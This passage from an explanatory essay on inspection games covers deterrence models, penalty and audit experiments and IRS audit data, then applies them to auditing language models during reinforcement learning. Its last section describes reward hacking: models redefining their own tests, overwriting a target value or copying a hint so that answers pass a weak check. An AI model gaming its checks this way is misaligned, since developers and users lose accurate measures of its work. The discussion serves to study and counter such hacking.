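If each group instead divides by its own largest gap, inspectors react as strongly to a successful catch as offenders do to a heavy fine. In the same case, the trough is then 6.6%, or 66 offenders, instead of less than one. However high the penalty, the trough never falls below about 61 offenders. The deterrent effect therefore depends heavily on how strongly inspectors are assumed to react compared with citizens.

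It also depends on the starting point. Half of the inspectors check at the start, although 5% would be enough to deter crime at a penalty of 100. If only 5% check at the start, crime first falls to a low of 8% under either copying rule. Only about five inspectors are checking at that point, and they could just as easily disappear by chance.

The result for very scarce inspectors, where the outcome depends on whether crime starts above or below c/b, has a similar origin. In each step of the simulation, one citizen and one inspector reconsider, so if there are a hundred citizens to every inspector, each inspector reconsiders a hundred times as often as each citizen. Scarce inspectors therefore learn very fast. Most of the result follows from this speed, but a real inspectorate that is short of staff may well learn slowly.

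Even the tendency towards extinction depends on the rule. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, compared two rules in a two-population game with the same circular structure as the inspection game. When individuals compared payoffs in pairs, as Ishikawa and Fontanari's citizens do, play spiralled away from the equilibrium at every finite population size. Under the *Moran process*, in which individuals reproduce according to their payoff relative to the population average, play spiralled towards the equilibrium once the population exceeded a critical size.

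Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, proves that the inward spiral cannot occur under rules based on payoff differences between pairs. Under the Moran process, a simulated population of 50 lost one of its behaviours within a few generations, while a population of 10,000 moved towards the equilibrium and stayed near it for a long time. These results are for payoffs of plus or minus 1, and a rule that uses average payoffs could behave differently with an inspection game's payoffs. Still, a large population whose members compare their payoffs with the average might keep both honest and dishonest passengers for so long that the eventual loss of one type would not matter in practice.

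### Judging violations by one's own catches

In the analysis so far, inspectors respond to the true violation rate, which Kolokoltsov and colleagues explicitly assume the inspector can see. A real inspector sees only the violations that checks reveal, and how many they reveal depends on how much the inspector checks.

In the ticket example's equilibrium, inspectors check 200 of every 1,000 trips and catch 10 dodgers. Suppose a manager regards 10 catches as normal, adds checks when there are more and cuts them when there are fewer. Staff illness then reduces the inspection rate to 10%. Passengers haven't yet noticed, so 5% still dodge, but inspectors catch only 5 of them. The manager concludes that dodging has halved and cuts checks further, although the lower inspection rate has already made dodging profitable.

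In the equations, this manager responds to v·m/m* instead of v. Deviations in the inspection rate now reinforce themselves, and the trace becomes (1 − m*)·c, which is always positive. In the example the trace equals 4, which multiplies small swings more than eightfold with every turn. This would exactly cancel the damping from a marginal cost of 25m.

Once the inspection rate drops below 1%, inspectors catch fewer than 10 people even if all 1,000 passengers dodge, so the manager keeps cutting inspections. Everybody dodging and nobody checking is a stable outcome for this manager. The catch record looks better than it did in equilibrium, although a single check would show that something was wrong.

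Counting catches per check removes this bias, because 5 catches in 100 checks is the same 5% as 10 in 200. A small sample still leaves the rate uncertain. If 5% of passengers dodge, an inspector who makes only 20 checks has a 36% chance of finding nothing. By the usual 95% standard, 20 checks with no catches are compatible with a violation rate as high as 14%.

When chance misleads the inspector, underestimates of the violation rate also last longer than overestimates. If the inspector happens to catch unusually many violations, they check more and soon learn that violations are no more common than usual. If they happen to catch unusually few, they check less and so collect less evidence that could correct the mistake. Over time, an inspector who relaxes after every quiet period will tend to underestimate the violation rate.

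A minimum rate of random checks, maintained even when violations seem rare, limits both problems. In the ticket example, a minimum of 2% would get the manager out of the trap, since inspectors would catch 20 people per 1,000 trips if everybody dodged. It would cost 100 per 1,000 trips, a tenth of what inspectors spend in equilibrium. It wouldn't deter anyone by itself, and the swings would continue, but the inspector would keep receiving evidence.

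## Tests with people, taxpayers and firms

If people followed the formulas exactly, a higher fine would change only how often inspectors check, and a higher reward for inspectors would change only how often people break the rule. A laboratory is a good place to test this because the experimenter can set every payoff and change one at a time. In the field, nobody knows exactly what a violation earns or what catching one is worth to an inspector, so field studies mostly test the simpler claim that people break a rule less often when they expect more checks.

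### Heavier penalties for theft

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for money at the University of Leipzig. The players first earned points in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half became inspectors for all 30 rounds. In each round, a computer matched two potential thieves, who could steal from each other, with two inspectors, who each watched one of them. Stealing brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and paid the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. About half of the players started with the light penalty and the rest with the heavy one.

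In equilibrium, the theft rate should be c/b = 5/10 = 50% under both penalties, while the inspection rate should fall from g/f = 5/6 = 83% under the lower penalty to 5/25 = 20% under the higher one. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the 15 rounds in each condition.

| | Equilibrium | Observed, light penalty first | Observed, heavy penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
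| Theft, heavy penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, light penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less under the heavy penalty, as the paradox of penalties predicts, but the drop was about 13 percentage points instead of the predicted 63. Theft fell by about 20 percentage points, although the theory predicted no change.

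The thieves weren't simply following their own interest, though. At the midpoints of these ranges, stealing under the light penalty brought about 5 − 0.56 × 6 = 1.6 points more than honesty, and over a third of the players stayed honest. Under the heavy penalty it lost about 5.5 points on average, and 44% of the players still stole. So theft responded to the penalty more than the equilibrium allows, but much less than it would have if everyone had chosen the better-paid option. (The worked payoffs in this section are original calculations from the published figures.)

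Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limits on strategic reasoning, which they study with simulated players. Each simulated player tracks how often it has met a theft or an inspection and picks the option that would have given it a higher payoff. Without noise, the theft and inspection rates swing widely but average close to the equilibrium.

They then added noise in two ways. The first affects only a player's estimate of what the other side will do. If that estimate is pure guesswork, a potential thief steals with probability g/f, so the penalty has its full effect on theft and none on inspection. No amount of this noise reproduced the Leipzig results. The second affects the whole decision, and the simulation fitted those results well when about half of each decision was random.

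A short calculation shows why the second version fits. Let x be the average advantage of stealing divided by the largest gain or loss a thief can have. When half of the decision is random, the player steals with probability (1 + x)/2, and inspectors follow a similar rule. Both rules hold at once when the stealing and inspection rates are each 62.5% under the light penalty and 38% under the heavy one, which is fairly close to what the players did.

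The noise describes how far people were from the best choice but doesn't show why. Rauhut and Junker also chose the amount of noise after seeing the data, and other kinds of noise might fit as well. A dislike of stealing could explain the honest players under the light penalty, but not the ones who kept stealing at a loss.

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same pattern from an experiment with 196 people. The design and the number of players match, so this is probably a second analysis of the same data and not a replication. The paper compares the players with *fictitious play*, a learning rule under which each player chooses the best response to everything the other side has done so far, and finds that people learned slowly. Theft might therefore have risen again if the experiment had run for more than fifteen rounds.

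### Rewards for inspectors and for the honest

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the prediction about inspectors' rewards with 200 people in a similar theft game. Theft fell, as predicted, when inspectors earned more for catching a thief, but inspectors also checked more often.

Tsebelis's advice to reward inspectors better therefore worked in the laboratory. However, the reason may simply be that the extra inspections deterred thieves.

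In theory, violations rise if an inspector pays a bonus to people found following the rule instead of fining violators. If the inspector in the ticket example pays a bonus of 5 to each honest passenger checked, a check that finds nothing costs 10 instead of 5, and the violation rate rises from 5% to (5 + 5)/(100 + 5) = 9.5%. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines and bonuses in a game between employers and employees. Fines reduced violations, as theory predicts when the employer collects them. Bonuses did much less harm than predicted.

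In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016), the same employer and employee played at least 70 rounds together, unlike the strangers who met only briefly in the Leipzig experiment. In each round the employee worked or shirked while the employer decided whether to inspect. Shirking saved the employee 15 points of effort. An inspection cost the employer 15 points, but if it caught the employee shirking, the employer kept the 20-point wage. In the one-round equilibrium, the inspection and shirking rates are therefore both 15/20 = 75%.

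Employers inspected in 70% of rounds, close to the equilibrium, but employees shirked in only 46%. At that rate of shirking, an inspection lost the employer 15 − 0.46 × 20 = 5.8 points on average. Employers may have accepted this loss to discourage later shirking, in line with Bianco's point about repeated games. They might also have misjudged how often employees shirked, or disliked paying for work that wasn't done.

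In theory, an employer and employee who play repeatedly can do much better than the one-round equilibrium. The employer could stop inspecting as long as the employee shirked only once every few rounds, and both would return to the one-round equilibrium if either broke the pattern. On average, the players did not follow this pattern, and the inspection rate rose to about 75% in the last third of the experiment.

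Other employers could also spend up to 5 points a round on extra fines or bonuses. Each point they spent took 3 points from the employee or added 3. A selfish employer playing a single round would spend nothing on fines or bonuses, so the equilibrium rates stay at 75%.

| What the employer could add | Inspection rate | Shirking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 46% |
| Extra fines, only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
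| Bonuses, only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Extra fines at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Bonuses at any time | 32% | 15% |

Extra fines seem to have worked mainly as a threat. In the version where fines required an inspection, 48% of employees who were caught shirking and received the largest fine shirked again in the next round, compared with 50% of those who were caught and received no fine.

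Bonuses worked best when employers could pay them without inspecting. When an employee worked and the employer had not inspected, the employer paid a bonus 95% of the time, usually the largest one. But employers in this game could always tell from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, and an inspection only gave them the right to withhold the wage. Tax offices and ticket inspectors have to check to find out whether someone complied, so the most successful arrangement in the table is the hardest for them to copy.

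### What offenders infer from a penalty

The paradox of penalties works only if violators learn that heavier penalties go with fewer checks. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured what people expect. In their experiment, 675 people played an online game once, in groups of three. One player could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, with higher chances costing more. The penalty ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. Depending on the version, the third player or the player in charge of detection set it, or the computer drew it at random. The potential taker saw the penalty but not the chance of detection, and could earn money by guessing that chance correctly.

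When a player had set the penalty, heavier penalties went with more detection, the opposite of what an inspection game predicts. Potential takers didn't anticipate this. Their average guess about detection changed by at most about 5 percentage points between the lightest and heaviest penalties. Individual takers disagreed, with 34% expecting more detection under heavier penalties and 33% expecting less.

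Heavier penalties therefore deterred people without changing their beliefs about detection. The regression estimates imply that, when the third player set the penalty, 74% of potential takers who expected a low chance of detection took the money at a penalty of 100, but only 32% did at a penalty of 1,300.

The players in charge of detection earned nothing from a catch, so they lacked the inspector's usual reason to inspect less once a heavy penalty had deterred violations. Only 27 of the 151 groups in which a player set the penalty had one of the two heaviest penalties, so the evidence that detection rises with the penalty is weak. The experiment is more informative about first reactions to a penalty, because players who meet once can't learn the inspection rate from experience, unlike the players in Osborne's steady state. Drivers who read about a new speeding fine are in a similar position,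 since they learn the size of the fine at once but the number of patrols only gradually.

### Changing the audit rate on purpose

Three field experiments varied inspections directly. They show how the inspected party responds, but not how an inspector would have chosen the inspection rate, because the experimenters set it.

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) worked with a company whose employees raised donations by telephone. Employees earned more when they reported more pledges, and some invented pledges. The company checked by calling back a sample of the supposed donors. During the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it told employees about. This changed their apparent risk of being caught while still letting the company measure the true amount of cheating.

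Many employees cheated more when the risk seemed lower, but a substantial share did not respond. Employees who thought the company treated them badly were more likely to take advantage of the lower risk. This looks more like a population whose members gain different amounts from cheating, including some "habitual compliers" in the sense of Graetz and colleagues, than one in which everyone switches at the same threshold. Zou's pollution data suggest the same, since air quality differed only slightly between monitored and unmonitored days.

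In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied road building in 608 Indonesian villages. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken had officials tell some villages, before construction began, that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the materials should have cost, and compared the estimates with the village accounts. In villages without the announcement, about 28% of the spending was missing. Telling villages that an audit was certain reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points.

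In the simplest model, raising the inspection rate from 4% to 100% should end all theft. Theft continued, probably because the expected penalty at an audit was low. The auditors mostly found faults in procedure and rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution. In the notation of the ticket table, df was then smaller than g for many villages, so even constant inspection couldn't deter them. Villages that expected an audit also gave more of the project jobs to relatives of officials, which is harder for an auditor to object to than missing gravel.

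Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran the third experiment with the Danish tax authority and more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters to some employees, chosen at random, threatening an audit with a probability of either 50% or 100%. Both the earlier audits and the letters raised self-reported income. Neither changed the income that employers and banks reported for taxpayers, because taxpayers hid well under 1% of it, which left almost no evasion to deter. They hid roughly 40% of the income that only they could report.

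### American audits and the tax gap

The IRS has sharply cut the share of tax returns it audits, which looks like a natural test on a much larger scale. According to the Tax Policy Center's *What is the audit rate?*, the IRS audited 0.9% of individual returns for 2011 and 0.3% of those for 2018. By September 2025, it had audited 0.36% of those for 2015 to 2023 combined, according to Big Ideas for Small Business, which cites the agency's latest data book.

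The high-income rates in the table come from an IRS statement and the IRS's *Compliance presence*. The last column shows the gross tax gap, the tax that people and firms owe but do not pay voluntarily and on time. Its first two figures come from the National Taxpayers Union's *Minding the Gap* (2024) and the last from the IRS (2024).

| Tax years | Individual returns audited | Audited, income above $10 million | Gross tax gap per year |
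|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | 0.9% (2011) | 13.6% (2012) | $441 billion |
| 2017–2019 | 0.3% (2018) | 9.2% (2018) | $540 billion, projected |
| 2021–2022 | 0.36% (average for 2015–2023) | 6.6% (2021) | $696 billion (2022), projected |

Audit rates for recent tax years are too low at first, because the IRS usually has three years to open an audit. According to another IRS statement, the audit rate for incomes above $10 million in tax year 2019 was 2.0% in September 2021 and 8.7% by May 2022. The high-income rates for 2018 and 2021 are fairly safe to compare, since the normal deadline had passed for both.

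The tax gap grew by 40% between 2014–2016 and 2022, while the economy grew by 41%. The agency estimates that taxpayers paid 85% of what they owed voluntarily and on time in both periods. These figures don't by themselves establish that cheating did not increase when audits fell by two-thirds.

The 85% for 2022 can't support that conclusion. The IRS calculated it largely from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and assumed that people with each kind of income still behaved as they had then. If taxpayers began cheating more in 2018, the projection would hardly show it. The next update, for tax year 2023, was due in autumn 2025. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported on 17 November 2026 that it had still not appeared. The $606 billion is the net gap, after late payments and enforcement. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure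 Policy And Staffing Impacts*, warns that the delay will make it harder to see how the recent staff cuts affect compliance.

Even a perfect measurement might show little change, because the IRS checks most income without audits. Employers report wages to the agency and withhold tax from them, and software compares the reports with what taxpayers declare. The inspection rate for wages is therefore close to 100% whatever happens to the audit rate, and each check costs almost nothing. In fiscal year 2025 the IRS closed 987,460 cases that began with a mismatch between a report and a tax return, about twice as many as the 497,621 audits it closed. Johnson gives the accuracy of reported wages as 99%. Taxpayers misreport about 55% of income for which the IRS gets little or no information from others, such as some farm and rental income. Any effect of fewer audits should show up in income that nobody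 else reports, and a national average dilutes it.

The figures miss some evasion. The IRS says its projections do not fully cover corporate tax, partnerships, foreign and illegal activities or digital assets. Johnson would like better measurement of what auditors miss. *Tax Fraud* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, estimates losses from tax fraud alone at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. That wide range suggests how little is known about undetected evasion.

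Audit results don't settle the matter either, because the share of audits that find something is v × d, and the records show only that product. The Tax Policy Center reports that 35% of audits of people with incomes above $10 million for 2011 ended with no change to the tax, compared with 8% for claimants of a tax credit for low-paid workers. Perhaps the IRS chose the wrong rich people to audit, or perhaps their advisers outmatched its examiners.

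The American figures are more informative about the inspector. The IRS employed 13,879 revenue agents in 2010 and 8,526 in 2019, according to its *Examination coverage and recommended additional tax after examination*. GAO's *Tax Compliance* (2022) found that the hours per audit more than doubled for people with incomes of $200,000 or more but stayed about the same for people with lower incomes. If there are 39% fewer agents and each audit takes twice as long, the agency can do about 69% fewer audits of this kind. The audit rate for incomes above $1 million fell by 78% between 2011 and 2018. For claimants of the low-income credit, whom the IRS mostly audits by post, it fell by half.

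Extra money briefly had the opposite effect. According to Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, the IRS began about 35,000 audits of people reporting over $400,000 in fiscal year 2023, 58,000 in 2024, when it had new funding, and 43,000 in 2025. CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* links a similar rise and fall in audit revenue to the hiring and later loss of staff. An agency like this audits as much as its budget allows, whereas the inspector in the basic equilibrium adjusts its audits until another one would just pay for itself.

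### Which predictions hold up

Inspectors check less when penalties rise, at least where they earn something from each catch. But the Leipzig inspectors cut their checks by about a quarter, while the predicted equilibrium cut was three-quarters. Raising a penalty would therefore save much less on inspections than the equilibrium implies.

The prediction that penalties have no effect on violations did worse. Theft in Leipzig and taking in the charity game both fell when penalties rose, and the players had no reason to think they faced more checks. These results leave only a weaker form of the paradox, in which inspectors' reactions can offset part of the deterrence. How large that part becomes after years of learning is unknown, because the longest of these penalty experiments lasted 15 rounds.

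None of the laboratory studies varied the cost of an inspection. Under the formula, a higher cost raises the violation rate but does not change the inspection rate. The predicted effect on violations is plausible, because paying inspectors more for a catch lowered theft, and making inspections cheaper should do much the same. The prediction that the inspection rate does not change is probably wrong for people. Rauhut's inspectors checked more when checking paid better, and the IRS cut its audits most where they had become most expensive.

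The half-random players from the Leipzig simulations give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose an inspection under the heavy penalty cost 8 points instead of 5. In equilibrium, theft would rise from 50% to 80% and inspection would stay at 20%. With half-random players, theft would rise from 38% to 45% and inspection would fall from 38% to 28%.

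## Auditing a model while it is trained

A developer who trains a language model can set both the audit rate and the penalty exactly. In much of current reinforcement learning for code and mathematics, a program checks each answer, and the result is the training score. This program is the *weak check*, a cheap automatic test that a model can learn to game. The *strong check*, such as a complete test suite or an expert's reading, is reliable but too expensive to run on every answer. An inspection consists of running the strong check on an answer that passed the weak one.

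### The audit rate at which hacking stops paying

Let a pass score A, a failure B and a caught hack K. Suppose that a hack always passes the weak check, that the strong check always exposes it, and that honest work succeeds with probability s. Honest work then scores sA + (1 − s)B on average. At audit rate m, a hack scores (1 − m)A + mK. The two are equal when

m* = (1 − s)(A − B)/(A − K).

This threshold is again g/f, where g is what a hack gains over honest work and f is what being caught takes away. (The threshold and the other worked figures in this section are original calculations.) If the strong check finds only a share d of the hacks it examines, the threshold rises to g/(df), as it does for ticket inspectors.

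The simplest penalty is to score a caught hack as a failure, so K = B. The scores then cancel out, and the threshold is 1 − s. A harsher penalty is K = 2B − A, which puts a caught hack as far below a failure as a pass is above it. This halves the threshold to (1 − s)/2.

| Success rate of honest work (s) | Audit rate needed, K = B | Audit rate needed, K = 2B − A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
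| 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% |

Better models need less auditing on the same problems, because they have less to gain from a hack. But s has to be the model's chance of honestly solving the problems on which it hacks. A model that solves 40% of all problems and hacks only where it would otherwise fail belongs in the first row of the table, not the third. An overseer who used the overall success rate would audit 30% of passes when 50% is needed.

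A training program with a fixed audit rate is a case of inspector leadership. Hacking should therefore disappear if the rate is above the threshold and spread if it is below, with no stable mix of hacking and honest behavior.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a model that writes programs. The researchers simulated a monitor that checked every program and gave the right verdict 90% of the time, with random errors. On average, a hack then scored 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, even though only about 35% of honest attempts succeeded and the monitor wrongly penalised some of the successful ones. The trained models performed in line with these expected scores.

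### Where training departs from calculation

The threshold is based on average scores, which are what a calculating fare dodger would compare. Many training methods instead compare each answer with other answers to the same problem. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

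Suppose a group of 16 answers contains four hacks that pass, scoring 3.5 each, and twelve honest failures, scoring 0.5 each. Each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56, so training reinforces hacking. If the overseer audits all four hacks and scores them as failures, every answer scores 0.5 and every advantage is zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the hacks. If the overseer instead gives each caught hack a score of K = 2B − A = −2.5, where A is the score for a pass and B the score for a failure, the advantages reverse exactly, to −1.68 for the hacks and +0.56 for the failures.

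A caught hack that scored −11.5 would have the same advantage of −1.68, because the heavier penalty also increases the standard deviation. In a group of only hacks and failures, any K below B gives caught hacks the same advantage. If the overseer audits such groups at random with probability m, the hacks' average advantage is proportional to (1 − m) − m = 1 − 2m. Training therefore makes hacking less likely only when m exceeds 50%, however heavy the penalty is.

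When all the answers in a group score the same, they provide no learning signal. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked an action. One weak check tested only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every answer soon passed, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no learning signal. Similarly, when every answer in a group is a hack, training doesn't reinforce the hacks further, but auditing all of them doesn't discourage them either.

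Training also cannot reinforce a hack that the model never tries. If one answer in 100,000 contains a particular hack and each training step uses 256 answers, the hack has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 40 steps and a 64% chance in 400. In experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, a flaw in the weak check did damage only when the model could reach the behaviour that exploited it. A long record without hacks may therefore mean that audits deter them, or only that the model hasn't come across one yet.

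Earlier training matters too, because a model begins with the habits it already has and changes only as updates accumulate. A fare dodger, by contrast, can start paying the day after hearing about new inspectors. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that a model can learn to hack when as little as 1% of its fine-tuning examples contain hacks. The behaviour came back during later reinforcement learning, which amplified it.

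### Which answers to audit

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how to allocate a limited number of strong checks. They used two existing environments and started each run from a model that had already learned to hack when trained without audits.

In the first environment, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solves programming problems from the website LeetCode. The weak check runs a test function that the model supplies, so a program can pass by redefining the tests. The strong check runs the problem's real test suite. At the start, 24.2% of answers were hacks. The second is the Countdown-Code environment of Khalifa and colleagues, where Qwen2.5-3B has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The usual hack replaces the target with whatever the model's expression equals. At the start, 25.4% of answers were hacks.

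Li and colleagues audited 33% of the answers that passed the weak check in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. Their preferred rule audits whole groups of answers, starting with the groups that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. For comparison, they audited whole groups in random order, or single answers at random. Each run lasted 40 steps, and the table shows the last ten in LeetCode. The first row comes from a single run, and the other rows include the range over three runs.

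| Passing answers audited | Score of a caught hack | Hacks | Answers that supply their own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 98% |
| A third, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% |
| A third, groups in random order | −2.5 | 36–52% | 84–95% |
| A third, single answers at random | −2.5 | 46–56% | 91–93% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% | 2–43% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% | 0.0–0.1% |

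Auditing the groups with the fewest passes removed hacking within about ten steps. It needed 53% as many strong checks as auditing random groups, and 51% as many as auditing random single answers. The number of checks was set as a share of all passing answers, so it fell as the hacks disappeared.

The last column is larger than the one before it because some programs supply their own tests and also solve the problem. Such a program keeps its full score even after an audit, so redefining the tests raises the score only when the solution is wrong. Doing so seems to have little or no downside for the model. Across the runs in the table, 29–44% of answers were correct in the last ten steps, with no clear difference between runs where hacking was widespread and runs where it was absent. This puts the LeetCode model in the first row of the threshold table, with s = 0.

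The thresholds in that row fit the results well. When a caught hack scores −2.5, random audits need to cover more than 50% of passes, and 33% was too few. When a caught hack scores the same as a failure, auditing every pass only makes hacking break even. Training then doesn't consistently push the model toward or away from hacking, which may be why the three fully audited runs with this penalty ended so far apart.

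Auditing the same share of passes succeeded when it began with the groups that had the fewest passes, because each check there reverses a larger advantage. For example, two groups of 16 might have 4 and 12 passes, all of them hacks. Each hack has an advantage of 1.68 in the first group and only 0.56 in the second, so the hacks' advantages add up to 6.7 in both groups. Reversing the first group takes 4 strong checks, while reversing the second takes 12. Reversing the first group offsets the second, so 4 checks, covering a quarter of all the passes, are enough to cancel the combined push towards hacking. If the groups were chosen at random, it would take checks on half of the passes.

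A low number of passes is also a sign of a hard problem, where honest work rarely succeeds and a hack gains the most. In the first five steps, 55–63% of the strong checks under this rule found a hack, compared with 44–46% for random groups.

Discouraging hacks in the audited groups also reduced them in the rest, because the same weights produce the model's answers to every problem. Fare dodgers, by contrast, may move to other lines when a transport company protects only some of them. On problems that the model had not seen in training, 0.1–0.3% of its answers were hacks, compared with 49–62% after random group audits and 14.9% at the start.

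Choosing which groups to audit did not help without a sufficient penalty. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step but scored caught hacks as failures, 46% of answers late in training were hacks, compared with 42% when they audited eight random groups. Lowering the score of a caught hack to −2.5 reduced the 46% to 0.04%. In a single run of the budgeted rule, a milder score of −0.25 also suppressed hacking. This fits the calculation above, in which a caught hack has to score below a failure, but how far below matters little.

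The hacking rate changed abruptly with the audit budget, as expected when an inspector is bound to a fixed rate. Auditing 20% of passes, fewest first, left hacking below 0.3% in both runs, while auditing 10% left it at 40% and 45%. These figures depend on when auditing starts. In a pilot where auditing began after 120 steps of training instead of 80, 31% of late answers were still hacks with the 20% budget. An overseer who waits may need a larger budget to remove the same hacking.

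In Countdown-Code, hacking fell to 0.08% in the first run with the same rule and rose to 50% in the one run that audited random groups. The random audits used 69% more strong checks, and the resulting model solved 5.3 percentage points fewer new problems. A selection rule that was given advance information about which answers were hacks did as well as auditing the fewest passes first, with 648 strong checks instead of 1,403. No real overseer has this information, but the comparison suggests how many strong checks a good, easily obtained signal of suspicion might save.

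Li and colleagues also tried to predict each outcome before training. They added up the advantages that the hacks would have after the planned audits, and predicted that hacking would disappear if the sum was negative. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The size of the sum was less useful, because another selection rule made it more negative than auditing the fewest passes first did, yet left more hacking.

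All of this evidence comes from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and from short runs that started after hacking had become established. It doesn't show whether hacking would return over longer training. In both environments the strong check was in fact easy to run, and Li and colleagues assumed that it made no mistakes. Oversight is harder when the strong check is a human expert, who takes longer and can make mistakes when tired.

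### Rare audits with heavy penalties

Becker's advice to combine the maximum penalty with minimal detection looks attractive when strong checks take a lot of resources. Li and colleagues prove that it works on average for training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. With these methods, audits affect the average update only through the probability that each hack is audited times the score it then loses (m × f in the ticket table). Auditing 2% of answers with a penalty of 100 therefore gives the same average update as auditing 20% with a penalty of 10.

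The average isn't enough, though, because each update uses only a small sample of answers. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Their weak check was a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and their strong check was the average of two more accurate reward models. An audited answer received the strong score minus a fine. The fine was proportional to the amount, beyond a set tolerance, by which the weak score exceeded the strong one. The audit rate times the fine's multiplier was 1 in every audited condition in the table.

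| Audit rate | Fine | Comparisons won against the model before reinforcement learning | Share of the score gain not backed by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |

Rare, heavy fines halved the unearned part of the score but hardly improved the answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the small improvement partly to noise. At a 2% audit rate, a few heavily fined answers dominated each update, with advantages as low as −28.7, compared with −7.5 at a 20% rate. More frequent audits also replace more scores with accurate ones, which could help even without fines. A model trained with 5% of its answers audited and their scores corrected, but without fines, won 68.0% of comparisons, so the corrections account for about a third of the improvement at that rate.

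Li and colleagues found a similar drawback in Countdown-Code. They audited single answers at random and scored a caught hack at −5.94 instead of −0.8, so that the average update matched that of a complete audit. Hacking fell below 1%, but the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained under the rule that audits the fewest passes first. Noise from the random auditing caused this gap, since a complete audit ended within about two points of the fewest-passes rule.

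Dividing by the standard deviation removes the extreme advantages, but also most of the benefit of a heavy fine. In a group of 16, no advantage can be lower than −3.75. When Li and colleagues set the score of a caught hack at −11.5 and audited only 10% of passes in LeetCode, fewest first, hacking fell to 2% by about the middle of the run but was back at 10% by the end. When training continued, it reached 45% within ten steps. An overseer who saw only the first half of the original run could easily have concluded that rare audits with a heavy fine worked.

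### When the score rises and correctness falls

Without audits, the training score can improve while the work gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a small example from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training on automatic checks. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a twelve-digit answer. A weak check tested only the last two digits. Each problem included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the check by copying the hint.

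After 20 rounds of training, the share of answers that passed the weak check had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. The share of correct answers equals the pass rate multiplied by the fraction of passes that are honest rather than hacks, so it falls whenever the drop in that fraction outweighs the rise in the pass rate.

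Moya and colleagues identify two forces behind the shift. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passes, and changes that make correct answers more likely than failures may favour hacks even more. In a simpler simulated learner, the outcome depended on the initial share of hacks among the passes. At 10%, correctness improved throughout the run. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start.

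Measured and true performance can also diverge without such an obvious shortcut. In another experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the weak check rewarded an explanation if the facts it cited were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to cite nearly every fact, for instance eight when only three mattered. Its measured score ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score raised that score to 0.871.

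A developer cannot reliably find such a problem by studying the training record more closely. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases, one in which every passing answer is correct and one in which some are hacks. The weak check gives the same scores in both, so training produces the same answers and updates. Any alarm based only on this record must therefore go off equally often in both cases. Knowledge of the task can help tell the cases apart, as when a programmer notices that a program has redefined its own tests, but using that knowledge is a kind of inspection.

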